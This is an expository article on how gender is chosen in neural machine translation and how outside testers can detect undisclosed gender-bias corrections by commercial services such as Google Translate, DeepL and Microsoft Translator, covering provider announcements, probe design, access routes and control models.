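# Detecting undisclosed gender-bias corrections in commercial translation services from their outputs

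## How translation systems choose a gender, and where a provider can change the choice

Machine translation services such as Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator now mostly use neural networks trained on very large collections of existing translations. Languages differ in how much they reveal about a person's gender, so a service often has to add a gender that the source text does not contain, most visibly when the text names someone's occupation. Providers have announced some features that change this choice, and researchers have reported changes in output that look like further, unannounced corrections. An outsider checking such a report usually has only the translations to work with, and first needs to know where the gender in them comes from.

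### Two sentences about a doctor

In the Finnish sentence *Hän on lääkäri*, the pronoun *hän* refers to a person of any gender. An English translation needs a subject, and the usual candidates are "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Both are correct, and nothing in the Finnish favours either. Translation into Finnish can lose the gender given in English. *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests* (2023) gives the example of "she is a software engineer" and "he is a software engineer", which both become *hän on ohjelmistoinsinööri*.

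English offers ways to avoid choosing a gender, such as "they" or "he or she", but systems use them unevenly. *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations* (2024) counted the pronouns in 28,000 back-translations, which are English sentences that DeepL translated into Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian, Turkish or Indonesian and then back into English. "They" appeared in two of them, while "he or she" and "he/she" together made up about 15%.

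The English sentence "The doctor has arrived" has no pronoun, but its French translation must be either *Le docteur est arrivé* or *La docteure est arrivée*, which differ in article, noun and participle. Greek uses the same noun for a male or female doctor, but the article before it still marks gender. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) shows Google Translate's Greek version of a sentence in which six people enter a bar. The translation made the doctor, the CEO and the plumber masculine and the nurse, the secretary and the cleaner feminine.

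Each of these sentences is a gender-ambiguous source, meaning a text that mentions a person without indicating their gender. Human translators face the same problem. In their survey *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) give the example of the cook in Daphne du Maurier's *Rebecca*, whose gender the novel never states. Translators into five languages had to choose a gender, and some made the cook a man and others a woman.

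The survey sorts languages into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, do not mark gender in third-person pronouns and express it only in a few word pairs like *sisko* (sister) and *veli* (brother). Notional gender languages, such as English and Danish, have gendered pronouns but leave most nouns unmarked. In grammatical-gender languages, such as French, Greek and Spanish, nouns carry gender and the words that go with them must agree. The Turkish sentence *o iyi bir arkadaş* ("she/he is a good friend") has no gender marks, while the Spanish *Ella es una buena amiga* has four. Problems arise when translating from a language with fewer gender marks into one with more.

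### The masculine default, and how frequencies turn into near-certainty

When the source gives no gender, most systems use masculine forms. This tendency, called the masculine default, appears in nearly every measurement. In the DeepL count above, "he" appeared 13,528 times and "she" 197 times, although every original English sentence had "she". Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put 1,019 occupations into simple sentences in twelve languages and translated them into English with Google Translate. The translations used male pronouns much more often than the share of men in those jobs in the United States would predict.

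Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues translated 9,805 short texts covering 436 occupation groups from English into French and Greek. Their score is (*p* − *r*) / *r*, where *p* is the observed share of masculine translations and *r* is a reference share. With *r* set at one half, a score of 0 means an even split and a score of 1 means every translation is masculine. Google Translate scored 0.92 into French and 0.97 into Greek, or roughly 96% and 98% masculine. Changing the surrounding text mostly made little difference to the gender chosen. Averaged over the six systems they tested, 374 of the 436 occupation groups received one gender in more than 80% of texts, and 293 received the same gender every time.

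A few occupations, chiefly nurses and midwives, are given feminine forms instead, so the pattern is a masculine default with some feminine stereotypes. It does not match the labour market closely. Most of the systems gave secretaries masculine forms in French over 80% of the time, although more than 90% of the people doing that work in France in 2023 were women. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) found that Google Translate's choices from Hungarian into English were closer to what people think of an occupation than to employment statistics. Newer systems show a similar mismatch. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which tested translation from Basque into Spanish and French with models including GPT-5, found that "housekeeper" was the job most consistently over-represented as masculine, although 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque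 labour market are women.

Whether all of this counts as bias depends partly on how one reads the masculine. "He" has long been used for a person of unknown gender, and *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations* objects to earlier studies that counted every "he" as a reference to a man. This objection affects how to interpret masculine forms, but not whether their proportion has changed, which is what a search for corrections has to establish.

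The mechanism behind the rigidity has two parts. A neural translation model produces its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the source sentence and the translation so far. Those probabilities reflect the training text. Savoldi and colleagues note, for example, that women spoke only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a widely used corpus of European Parliament proceedings. Suppose that for *Hän on lääkäri* the model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 25%. If the system chose at random with these probabilities, about one translation in four would have "she".

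Systems generally search for the most probable translation instead of drawing one at random. They usually use beam search, which keeps a handful of the likeliest partial sentences, extends each of them and returns the best complete one. A 70% probability of "he" then becomes "he" every time. Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared random drawing with beam search on German-to-English translation. Random drawing recovered 35% of the cases of "she" in the human reference translations, while beam search recovered 4%. Some of the gap may come from training, because they trained the beam-search model for much less time so that both systems would reach the same overall quality score. In the opposite direction, beam search increased the share of the feminine pronoun *sie*, which can mean "she", "they" or "you" and is more common in German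 than *er* ("he"). This supports the explanation that beam search increases the share of whichever pronoun is already more common.

DeepL's choice of pronoun for the same sentence often varied over a hundred repetitions in shuffled order, so a single translation is weak evidence of what a service normally does.

### Where a provider can intervene

Bias mitigation means any deliberate step a provider takes to change the gender pattern of its translations. Providers can intervene at points ranging from the model's training text to the page that displays the translation.

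**Training data.** Before training a model, a provider can add sentences with feminine forms, or remove or down-weight skewed ones. Savoldi and colleagues warn that simple balancing, such as evening out the number of male and female speakers, does not guarantee fairer output, since texts also differ in how they describe women and men. Because the provider has trained a new model, a user would see the gender change for many occupations at once, along with unrelated changes in wording.

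In **fine-tuning**, the provider trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, such as one with equal numbers of women and men. The user sees changes much like those from retraining, but smaller. Feminine forms become more frequent, most reliably in sentences that resemble the new examples, and other phrasing may change slightly.

**Tags on the input.** A provider can train a model to choose a gender based on a marker placed before the source sentence. Google (2018) divided its training sentences into those with feminine, masculine and ungendered words and added such a marker, so that the model could produce either gender on request. *Gender-Aware Natural Language Translation* (Kuczmarski and Johnson, 2018) describes the surrounding system, which sends an eligible query to the model three times, once with a masculine marker, once with a feminine marker and once with none. Users never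 see the marker, so if a provider added the feminine one to every sentence about engineers without disclosing it, users would see only that feminine translations had replaced masculine ones.

**Choice among candidate outputs.** Beam search produces a list of candidate translations, and the provider can choose among them by a rule other than probability. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, forced the list to contain both genders and then reranked it using gender clues in the source, without retraining. The doctor sentence is gender-ambiguous and has no such clues, so the provider would need its own preference. The user would see a fluent sentence, often the same as before except for a pronoun or word ending.

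**Rewriting the finished translation.** A post-processing rule alters a translation after the model has produced it. The rule can be as simple as replacing "she" with "he or she", or the provider can train a second model to do the rewriting, as Google did in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English. The user would see the same translation as before except for the gendered words. In French, a crude rule might be detectable because it changes *le docteur* to *la docteure* but not the participle, which leaves an agreement error.

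**Display of alternatives.** Finally, a service can show feminine and masculine translations side by side. Google has announced such a feature, which it calls gender-specific translations. Until 2018, Google Translate gave one translation per query, which skewed masculine for words such as "doctor" (Kuczmarski, 2018, *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*). For some queries, the website now shows either two versions or a message that Google's help page words as "Gender-specific translations are limited". An API, the interface through which software requests translations, typically returns one string and so only one gender.

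None of these methods has become standard. In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 100 studies and concluded that the problem has no simple technical solution. A provider may well use several methods at once and vary them by language pair.

### Did it change, was it meant, and did anyone say so?

Suppose a service translates the Finnish doctor sentence as "He is a doctor" in spring and "He or she is a doctor" in autumn. Anyone who reports that the provider has secretly corrected its gender bias is making three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

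A black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, can show an outsider that the outputs changed. The tester sends the same sentences on different dates, often enough to rule out ordinary variation, and compares the results.

A shift towards feminine or neutral forms does not prove that the provider meant to reduce bias. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, measured how often open models chose the masculine in Italian when the English gave no clue to gender. One model did so in 85.6% of the cases where they could detect a gender. The figure was 75.2% after instruction tuning, a common step in which developers train a model on tasks phrased as requests (here translation tasks). An outsider who saw only the outputs could easily have mistaken that drop for a gender correction. Conversely, a provider may have put a correction in place before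 anyone began measuring, in which case there would be no change to observe.

A change in output is undisclosed if no public statement by the provider covers it for that language pair, access route and date. For example, an announcement about English-to-Spanish translation on a website does not cover Finnish-to-English translation through an API. Calling a change undisclosed does not imply that the provider concealed it, since a provider may replace a model without listing every effect, and may not know of this one.

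How a system chose a gender matters to users because many cannot check the translation. *The power of Prompts* (2024) points out that most people who use machine translation may not be proficient in at least one of the two languages. An English reader who sees "she" in a text translated from Finnish cannot tell whether the original identified the person as a woman, the model guessed, or a rule inserted the word. People who notice a wrong gender have to fix it, and Savoldi and colleagues give the example of a woman who must spend extra time removing masculine forms from her own translated biography. An automatic correction by the provider may spare her that work, but if the provider doesn't disclose it, she cannot know which languages it covers or when it might stop.

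Researchers who test a translation service measure the model and any hidden correction together. If a model makes 95 of 100 test occupations masculine and a post-processing rule changes 40 of those to "he or she", a researcher will record 55 masculine translations and may credit better training data. The model is still as skewed as before, and any sentence the rule misses will show it. Hidden corrections also make it harder to compare results over time. Prates and colleagues published their code and data in 2018 but warned that they could not guarantee that anyone would reproduce their results, because Google could change the algorithm.

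## What providers have said about their gender features

Before reporting an undisclosed change, a tester has to know what the provider disclosed. A tester who translates *O bir doktor* from Turkish on Google Translate's website and sees "She is a doctor" above "He is a doctor" is seeing a feature that Google announced in 2018. Any test should therefore start with a search of the provider's announcements, help pages and release notes. For each feature, the tester needs the date, the language pairs, the kind of text (word, sentence or document) and the access route.

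### Google in 2018: detect, generate, check

In December 2018, Kuczmarski announced gender-specific translations on the Google Translate website. They covered single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. Google added gender labels to its dictionary for single words and built a new three-step pipeline for sentences.

The first step was to decide whether a Turkish query was gender-ambiguous. Turkish often leaves out the pronoun *o*, so searching for it was not enough. *Biliyor mu?*, which has no pronoun, can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google therefore trained a neural network on thousands of Turkish examples that human raters had judged to be gender-neutral or not. The company estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous.

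In the second step, the translation model used the markers described earlier to produce feminine, masculine and default versions. It produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

The third step compared the two versions. Google showed both only if each had the right gender and they were otherwise identical. If one contained "really" and the other "actually", the user saw only the default translation. Google called this step "quite conservative" and put overall recall, the share of eligible queries that received both versions, at around 60%. With about 10 in every 100 Turkish queries estimated to be eligible, that recall implies that about 6 showed both versions and the other 4 showed a single translation, in whichever gender the model produced by default.

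If a probe about an engineer returned two translations and the same probe about a doctor returned one, the cause could be a stray synonym that failed the third step, so the difference would not show that Google kept a list of specially treated jobs.

### Google in 2020: translate, then rewrite

The 2018 method did not extend well to other languages. It missed up to 40% of eligible queries, and each new source language needed its own labelled data for the detection step. In April 2020 Google announced a replacement that begins with an ordinary translation. If the source is gender-neutral but the translation is gendered, a second model rewrites the translation in the other gender. A final check confirms that nothing else changed.

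To train the rewriter, Google used a program to swap the pronouns in a large collection of English text. Some pronouns have more than one possible replacement, since "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her car". Google used a language model trained on millions of English sentences to choose the best one. The rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

Google used the new rewriting method for translations from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English, and switched Turkish-to-English translation to it. It released gendered translations of sentences from English into Spanish at the same time, but produced them with the older three-step approach. Rewriting is simpler in English because changing a pronoun is often enough, while Spanish articles and adjectives may also have to change.

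Google defined bias as making a gender choice that the source does not specify. It measured bias reduction as the relative fall in the rate of such choices from the existing system to the new one, so a fall from 90% to 45% is a reduction of 50%. Google reported reductions of at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% with the old method to 95% with the new one. When the system showed a pair, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

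These figures come from Google and describe what the user sees. A sentence no longer counts as biased once both versions appear, whichever gender the model produced first. A system could therefore reach 95% even if its initial translation still made every doctor a man, and a program that received only that translation would get no improvement.

The announced features work on words, phrases and sentences. In 2020 Google said it planned to extend the work to whole documents. MultiLingual's *Google Releases Dataset to Address Gender Bias* quotes the company's AI team, which describes using surrounding sentences as a research area because conventional systems translate each sentence separately. Google researchers released a dataset of translated Wikipedia biographies for that research, not as a product feature.

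It is harder to establish where the feature works today. According to Pocketnow's *Google Translate can now suggest gender-specific translations*, it reached the iOS app about three years after the web launch. In a 2024 version of its help page *Get gendered translations*, Google still told readers to use a browser. The June 2026 version drops that instruction, but Google warns there that the feature does not yet work with all Google Translate options. Google says the feature offers pairs for single words in "several languages" and for short phrases and sentences in "fewer", but does not name the languages. Neither of the technical posts from 2018 and 2020 describes the pairs as available through the translation API. A tester can confirm from the help page that the feature exists in 2026, but not whether it covers, say, Estonian into English.

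The help page also explains that the two versions are listed alphabetically by gender label, so in English "feminine" comes before "masculine". A script that saves only the first translation on the page would record a feminine form every time a pair appeared. A researcher using it might then report a large shift towards feminine forms that came entirely from the display order.

### Microsoft: a Bing feature and an API setting

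Microsoft has announced two gender features. One, introduced in *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (8 March 2023), offered feminine and masculine alternatives for translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian. It appeared in Bing Search and Bing Translator, but the announcement did not extend it to the API that Microsoft sells to developers.

The Bing feature begins with a coreference model, which works out which words in a text refer to the same person. In Microsoft's example, "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", the model takes "her" as evidence that the lawyer is a woman and leaves the driver's gender undetermined. The system then rewrites its translation in several ways and discards candidates that break grammatical constraints. If several remain, the translation model scores each one against the English source, and the highest-scoring one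 becomes the alternative translation. *Bing Search*, an entry in Microsoft's design library, shows the result in a March 2023 screenshot. For "Let's get our lawyer's opinion on this issue", Bing gives versions with *nuestra abogada* and *nuestro abogado*, again with the feminine first.

Microsoft's post gives no coverage or error rates, though the company released a test set of ambiguous sentences with it. The post shows that Microsoft hosted the feature as a separate "gender debias service". Two large providers have therefore openly built systems that rewrite gender after translation. A hidden rule of the same kind would not be technically unusual, but this isn't evidence that any provider has one.

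Microsoft added the second feature as it moved towards large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text models behind chatbots. In *Announcing a new Azure AI Translator API (Public Preview)*, Doss (2025) announced a choice between standard neural translation and an LLM for each request, along with what Microsoft called "gender translation". Microsoft's documentation for a later preview listed the settings as male, female and neutral.

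General release followed in June 2026 with Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026). Its sample code requests a Spanish translation with the gender set to female. The source sentence is about a doctor and already contains "she", so the example does not show how the setting handles ambiguous text.

Current Microsoft documentation describes the gender setting only for LLM translation, and gives GPT-5.1 as an example of an available model. Neither that overview nor the announcement specifies which gender the service defaults to when the developer omits the setting. If a tester's results change from "he" to "she" after a switch from standard translation to an LLM, the change may reflect the different model rather than a correction by Microsoft. Test records therefore need to include the API version, the model and the gender setting.

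### Apple: a choice for each person

Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* describes a "grammatical gender" feature that shipped in the Translate app with iOS 17 in 2023. The feature covers translation from English into Spanish, French and Portuguese. Users can choose a gender separately for each person whose gender the English text doesn't specify.

Apple contrasts this with earlier work that made everyone in a sentence masculine or everyone feminine. In "The doctor met the nurse", those two options leave out the translations in which the doctor and the nurse differ in gender. A sentence with *n* such people has 2ⁿ possible translations, so this one has four.

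Apple's translation model produces one sentence containing the gendered alternatives, rather than generating every version separately. To prepare the training data, Apple uses specialised tools to find people whose gender is ambiguous in the English sentences and to add both gendered forms to the translations. Each pair of forms, such as *el pintor / la pintora*, is linked to the English word that controls it. When the user picks a gender for the painter, the app can select all the matching forms without translating again.

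Apple thus handles gender during training, whereas Google and Microsoft handle it after translation. An outsider looking for a separate rewriting step in Apple's system would not find one, even though Apple deliberately built the system to handle gender. Finding no post-processing rule is therefore not evidence that a service lacks bias mitigation.

*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) described the method in July 2024, about ten months after iOS 17 came out. Anyone who searched only the research literature in late 2023 would have missed a feature already on people's phones. Apple's account is undated and covers only the app. It doesn't mention a programming interface or document translation.

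### Amazon: a benchmark, not a feature

Amazon's main publication on the subject is a test dataset, MT-GenEval. Amazon Science describes it in *Dataset helps evaluate gender bias in machine translation models*, and Slator's *Amazon Translation and Machine Translation* dates it to December 2022. Amazon Science's *MT-GenEval* repository covers translation from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

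MT-GenEval measures whether a system gets gender right when the context makes it clear. In "The doctor finished her shift", for instance, "her" indicates a woman, so a masculine translation would be an error. The benchmark leaves out gender-ambiguous sources, so it does not test for the masculine default. Publishing the benchmark does not commit Amazon to any particular behaviour in Amazon Translate.

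Machine Translate's *August 2023 newsletter* (2023) reports that Amazon Translate had launched "morphologically-aware glossaries". A glossary is a customer's own list of required translations, and this kind can adjust word endings to fit the sentence, which could affect gendered words. It affects only customers who load one, so a tester who sends requests without a glossary would not notice it.

### DeepL: what the release notes contain

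DeepL's July 2026 feature list includes formality, alternatives, glossaries and style rules, but no gender feature. Formality controls how politely a translation addresses the reader. Alternatives let users choose another wording, which may have a different gender.

The months that need the closest reading are June to October 2023, because researchers have reported a shift in DeepL's pronouns in that year. The API changelog from DeepL groups its entries for 2023 by quarter, and three quarters overlap with those months:

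- From April to June, DeepL added formality for Japanese, its own PDF translation, a collection of sample API requests and an option in its library for the programming language PHP.
- From July to September, it launched its paid service in South Korea, added Portuguese, Russian and Chinese to its glossaries, and accepted requests in the JSON format at all remaining API addresses.
- From October to December, it added Excel files and released an early version of a "context" parameter.

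None of these nine entries mentions gender, pronouns or an update to the translation model. The context parameter comes closest, since it lets a developer guide a translation with surrounding text that might reveal someone's gender. But it has no effect on requests that omit it.

The changelog records features for developers, so one would not expect it to mention a change in the website's translations. Two of the nine items, PDF translation and the South Korean launch, link to posts on DeepL's blog. Anyone calling the 2023 shift undisclosed would also have to check the blog, the press releases and archived help pages from those months.

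DeepL does announce major new models. Its *Another breakthrough in AI translation quality* introduced a "completely new translation system" in 2020. In July 2024 the company launched a specialised LLM for translation and editing, which it announced in a press release (DeepL, 2024). The four headline points introducing that model cover its lead over competitors, the number of edits its translations need, its technology and training data, and security, but not gender. In the last quarter of 2024, DeepL added a parameter that let API users select the newer models. Between the launch and that addition, tests through the website and the API could have reached different models.

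DeepL's changelog lists no gender control up to November 2026. Since late 2025, API customers have been able to attach written instructions to a request. DeepL gives the example of requesting a "friendly, diplomatic tone", and a customer could presumably request feminine forms in the same way. That would be the customer's choice rather than a correction by DeepL.

### Why silence is weak evidence of concealment

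A provider's silence about a change is weak evidence of concealment if providers often say nothing when they have nothing to hide. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a provider is concealing a gender correction. A concealing provider would certainly be silent. If an innocent one would also be silent 90% of the time, finding no announcement raises the probability of concealment to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 11%. If innocent providers were silent only 20% of the time, it would rise to about 36%.

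The numbers are invented, but the providers' documents suggest that the first case is closer to reality. Release notes tend to list things that customers can switch on or that might break their software. They describe model updates more vaguely, if at all. In March 2026, for example, DeepL wrote that it had "improved overall quality of the models" behind the API for Write, its text-editing product, without listing what had changed in their output.

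Google announced gender-related changes to its translation service in 2018 and 2020. Outsiders can't calculate how often it discloses such changes, because they don't know how many it made without announcing them. The announcements therefore don't establish that Google's silence at other times means it changed nothing.

General announcements can also make a change hard to classify. When DeepL launched an LLM in 2024, it disclosed that the model had changed, but the announcement's headline points did not mention pronouns. Calling a pronoun shift that month simply "disclosed" or "undisclosed" would mislead readers. A tester should report that the provider announced a new model and that the announcement did not cover gender. The table below lists these facts separately.

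| Date | Provider and access route | What the provider disclosed | Gaps and position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2018 | Google, website | Feminine and masculine versions of single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and of sentences from Turkish into English | About 60% recall for Turkish; no API offer in the technical post |
| Apr 2020 | Google, Google Translate interface | Pairs for sentences from English into Spanish, and from Finnish, Hungarian, Persian and Turkish into English | Documents only planned; the June 2026 help page still describes the feature but names no language pairs |
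| Dec 2022 | Amazon Science, public dataset | A benchmark for English into eight languages, for cases where context makes gender clear | No gender feature and no stated policy for ambiguous sources |
| Mar 2023 | Microsoft, Bing Search and Bing Translator | Feminine and masculine alternatives for English into Spanish, French and Italian | No coverage or error rates; no API or document offer; Microsoft's 2026 API release describes a different feature |
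| 2023 | Apple, Translate app from iOS 17 | A gender choice for each ambiguous person, for English into Spanish, French and Portuguese | Account undated; no mention of an API or documents |
| Apr–Dec 2023 | DeepL, API | Nine changelog entries, none on gender or translation-model updates | Dated only by quarter; no record of changes to the website |
| Jul 2024 | DeepL, new translation model | A specialised LLM; headline points on quality, technology and security | No headline point on gender; API choice of model followed in the last quarter |
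| Sep 2025 | Doss, Azure API preview | Choice of standard translation or LLM for each request, with gender control through LLMs | Replaced by the general release of June 2026 |
| Jun 2026 | Microsoft, Azure API | General release of the gender control for LLM translation | No stated default when the developer sets no gender; no such control for standard translation |
| Nov 2026 | DeepL, API | Glossaries, style rules and written instructions from customers | No dedicated gender control |

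## Collecting outputs that can reveal a correction

Once testers know what a provider has announced, they can start collecting translations. They can't count on being able to collect earlier output later, because the provider may have replaced the system that produced it. The first collection therefore has to be careful enough to serve as the baseline for all later ones.

### Language pair and direction

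The source language should leave gender open where the target language pushes the service to choose one, as in translation from Finnish into English or from English into French. Finnish into English is easier to label because the gender usually appears in a single pronoun.

Back-translation through some genderless languages yields few usable pronouns. In *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations*, about three quarters of the DeepL back-translations through Turkish and Hungarian had no pronoun, compared with 6 of the 5,600 through Finnish. A tester working from Turkish might need several times as many sentences as one working from Finnish to collect the same number of pronouns.

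The pair should also have a gender pattern that a correction would visibly change. Basque into Spanish or French would qualify, because *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* found a preference for masculine forms in every system it tested. Finally, the tester should check whether the provider has announced a gender feature for the pair, as Google did for Finnish into English.

### Writing the probes

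A probe should contain nothing that reveals the person's gender. That rules out gendered pronouns and family words, titles such as "Mrs", most first names, and many sentences from existing test sets. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a set of sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". WinoMT and Amazon's MT-GenEval both test cases where the context makes the gender clear.

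Job titles can indicate gender too. Farkas and Németh removed Hungarian titles such as *védőnő*, which refers to a female health worker, and *színész* (actor), which can refer to anyone but more often refers to a man. They also removed religious posts, which left 742 occupations.

A native speaker should check the finished sentences. If researchers write probes in English and have the service translate them, the wording comes from the system under test. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) used Google Translate to draft test sentences in six genderless languages, and four annotators then corrected mistranslations and added gender-neutral pronouns where necessary.

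Each probe needs comparison probes that differ from it in only one feature. These examples are for Finnish-to-English translation, with a gap where the English needs a pronoun.

| Feature changed | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | *Hän on insinööri* ("… is an engineer") | *Hän on sairaanhoitaja* ("… is a nurse") |
| Synonym | *Hän on ohjelmoija* ("… is a programmer") | *Hän on koodari* ("… is a coder") |
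| Number | *Hän on insinööri* | *He ovat insinöörejä* ("They are engineers") |
| Adjective | *Hän on insinööri* | *Hän on hyvä insinööri* ("… is a good engineer") |
| Spelling | *Hän on insinööri* | *hän on insinööri* (small first letter) |
| Position | *Insinöörinä hän tekee pitkiä päiviä* ("As an engineer, … works long days") | *Hän tekee pitkiä päiviä insinöörinä* ("… works long days as an engineer") |

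English "they" has no gender, so the plural is used here only to check the labelling. The Finnish word for "they" is *he*, so a poorly written script would count an untranslated plural as masculine. French has masculine and feminine plurals, so in translation from English into French the plural tests which gender the service chooses.

Farkas and Németh found that even a capital letter or a missing optional article could change the pronoun in Google Translate's translation of a Hungarian sentence. If a tester tidies up the punctuation between two rounds of collection, a resulting change in pronouns may look like a correction.

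Changing one noun can also affect words far away from it. *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations* (2020) gives French translations of an informal question about pay, addressed either to a manager or to a secretary. The manager was translated as masculine and the secretary as feminine. The translation of "prior to flying out", at the other end of the sentence, also changed, from *avant de prendre l'avion* to *avant mon départ*.

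The measured effect of adjectives depends on the kind of probe. When Stanovsky and colleagues put "handsome" before the men and "pretty" before the women in their sentences, Google Translate's gender accuracy rose by 10.4 percentage points in Spanish and 11.2 in Russian. *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021) tested DeepL, Microsoft and Google on over 70,000 sentences and also found a large effect from adjectives, with a smaller one from verbs.

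*GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) combined 30 occupations with 15 adjectives in sentences without gender cues, such as "The clever assistant finished the work". In Greek, German and Spanish, male-dominated and gender-balanced occupations were translated as masculine 87% to 93% of the time, whatever the adjective. Adjectives made a difference only for female-dominated occupations, where "pleasant" and "shy" made a masculine translation less likely. A tester who tried adjectives only on engineers and mechanics would probably see no effect, so the list should include some occupations whose translated gender varies.

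### Why the access route has to stay the same

For *Does AI Reflect Human Behaviour?* (2023), Smacchia, Za and Arenas wrote three Italian sentences about each of ten jobs, five held mostly by women and five mostly by men. Italian sentences don't need a subject, so these could leave the person's gender open. The researchers sent all 30 through the APIs of Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Azure one sentence at a time, as a single text, and as a document.

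For the jobs held mostly by women, Google used feminine forms in 66% of translations when the sentences were submitted singly or as one text, but in 6% when they were submitted as a document. DeepL's share rose from 80% to 100%, and Azure's was 53% however the sentences were submitted.

The paper prints Google's document result as "6% female translations vs 100% male translations", which cannot be right. According to the text, one sentence, about a carer, came out feminine and the rest masculine. One sentence in 15 is 6.7%, so the masculine figure should be about 93%. This agrees with the paper's combined figure of 47% feminine for Google's three routes, which corresponds to 1 + 10 + 10 feminine translations out of 45.

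If a tester had submitted a document in spring and single sentences in autumn, the number of feminine translations would have risen from 1 to 10 out of 15. The tester could then have reported a new gender correction at Google when only the method of submission had changed. Percentages based on 15 sentences are rough, but a difference of nine is too large to ignore.

Smacchia and colleagues suggest that a tool may keep using the gender of its first translation, which they call "converging bias". This fits their results for GPT-3.5, an LLM. In one continuing chat, where the women's jobs came first, it translated 73% of the sentences about men's jobs in the feminine. When they reset the chat before each sentence, it translated none of them in the feminine. The explanation fits Google's document less well, because the only feminine translation seems to have been the first in the file. Google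 may have used a different model for documents, or split the text differently.

A service's website can behave differently from other routes to the same service. Farkas and Németh reported that in 2020 Google's website showed paired feminine and masculine translations from Hungarian only for single sentences. A tester should therefore choose one main route and treat results from any other as a separate series.

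### Repeats, order and records

The simplest method is to send one probe per request. In *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests*, DeepL always gave "he" for a task sent alone, but a mixture of pronouns when one input contained several tasks. Each of the study's hundred runs used a different ordering of the same list, so they show how the pronoun varies with the neighbouring sentences, but not how much it varies when a user sends the same text again.

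The tester has to repeat identical requests to measure how stable the service's answer is. These repeats all concern one sentence, so ten identical answers aren't ten independent pieces of evidence about how the service treats occupations in general. Testing more occupations makes the result more general.

The order of requests should be random even when each probe is sent separately. If all the sentences about doctors are sent in the morning and all those about engineers in the afternoon, an update to the service at noon will look like a difference between the two jobs. Smacchia and colleagues always began with the women's jobs, so on the routes where earlier sentences could influence later ones, their design cannot fully separate the effect of a job from the effect of its place in the list.

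For every request, the tester should store:

- the exact text sent and the complete raw text returned, before any cleaning
- the date, time and time zone
- the language pair, route, API version and model, if the provider names one
- every setting, including formality, glossary, context and gender
- the account and the location of the request, which Smacchia and colleagues suggest may affect the output

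The raw text matters most, because anyone who doubts the labels can then label it again.

### A control model

A control model is an open translation model that the tester runs on their own computer, so they know what happens to its output. With the same model file, software and settings, and with random sampling turned off, the model should return the same translations in both rounds. If its results change, the cause is the tester's own probes, software or labelling.

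Zahraei and Emami ran Google Translate and several open models, including NLLB-200, mBART-50 and SeamlessM4T, on the same sentences from languages such as Finnish and Turkish. Any of these open models could serve as a control. If the tester uses an LLM instead, the settings need more care. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) ran the open model TowerInstruct at a low temperature, 0.2, to get consistent translations. A lower temperature makes a model depart less often from its most probable next word.

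The control also has to translate the probes competently. Hackenbuchner and colleagues ran an open model, EuroLLM, alongside the commercial systems. It gave the fewest masculine translations into Greek, German and Spanish, at 66% on average, but the researchers attribute this partly to its mistakes. In Dutch, 22% of its translations were errors.

A control model can help identify probes that give misleading results. If both the service and the control switch from "he" to "she" when the Finnish word for "programmer" is replaced with the one for "coder", the cause may well be the Finnish words rather than a correction. But a control model can't show what DeepL or Google would produce without a correction, because its training data are different.

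### Direct translation or back-translation

Direct translation starts with a text in the source language, such as a Finnish probe, and uses the service once. Back-translation uses the service twice and suits testers who can't write Finnish.

Its weakness is that the service produces the Finnish text. In one DeepL example from *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations*, "performs support tasks" came back as "takes care of support tasks". If an update leads the service to choose a different Finnish verb, the pronoun in the returned English may change even though the Finnish-to-English system has not. A tester who kept only the final English could not tell which translation step had changed.

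Saving the Finnish text from the first round helps the tester tell which leg of the round trip changed. In the second round, the tester translates both the old Finnish and the newly generated Finnish back into English. If the old Finnish still gives "he" and the new Finnish gives "he or she", the change came through the first leg. If the old Finnish now gives "he or she" as well, the second leg has changed. For a new study, direct translation is better because the source text stays fixed from the start.

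### Labelling the gender of each translation

For short English translations, a script that searches for pronouns may be enough. Zahraei and Emami used one and found no errors when they checked its results by hand, though their sentences were brief and simple. Translations into languages with grammatical gender take more work to analyze.

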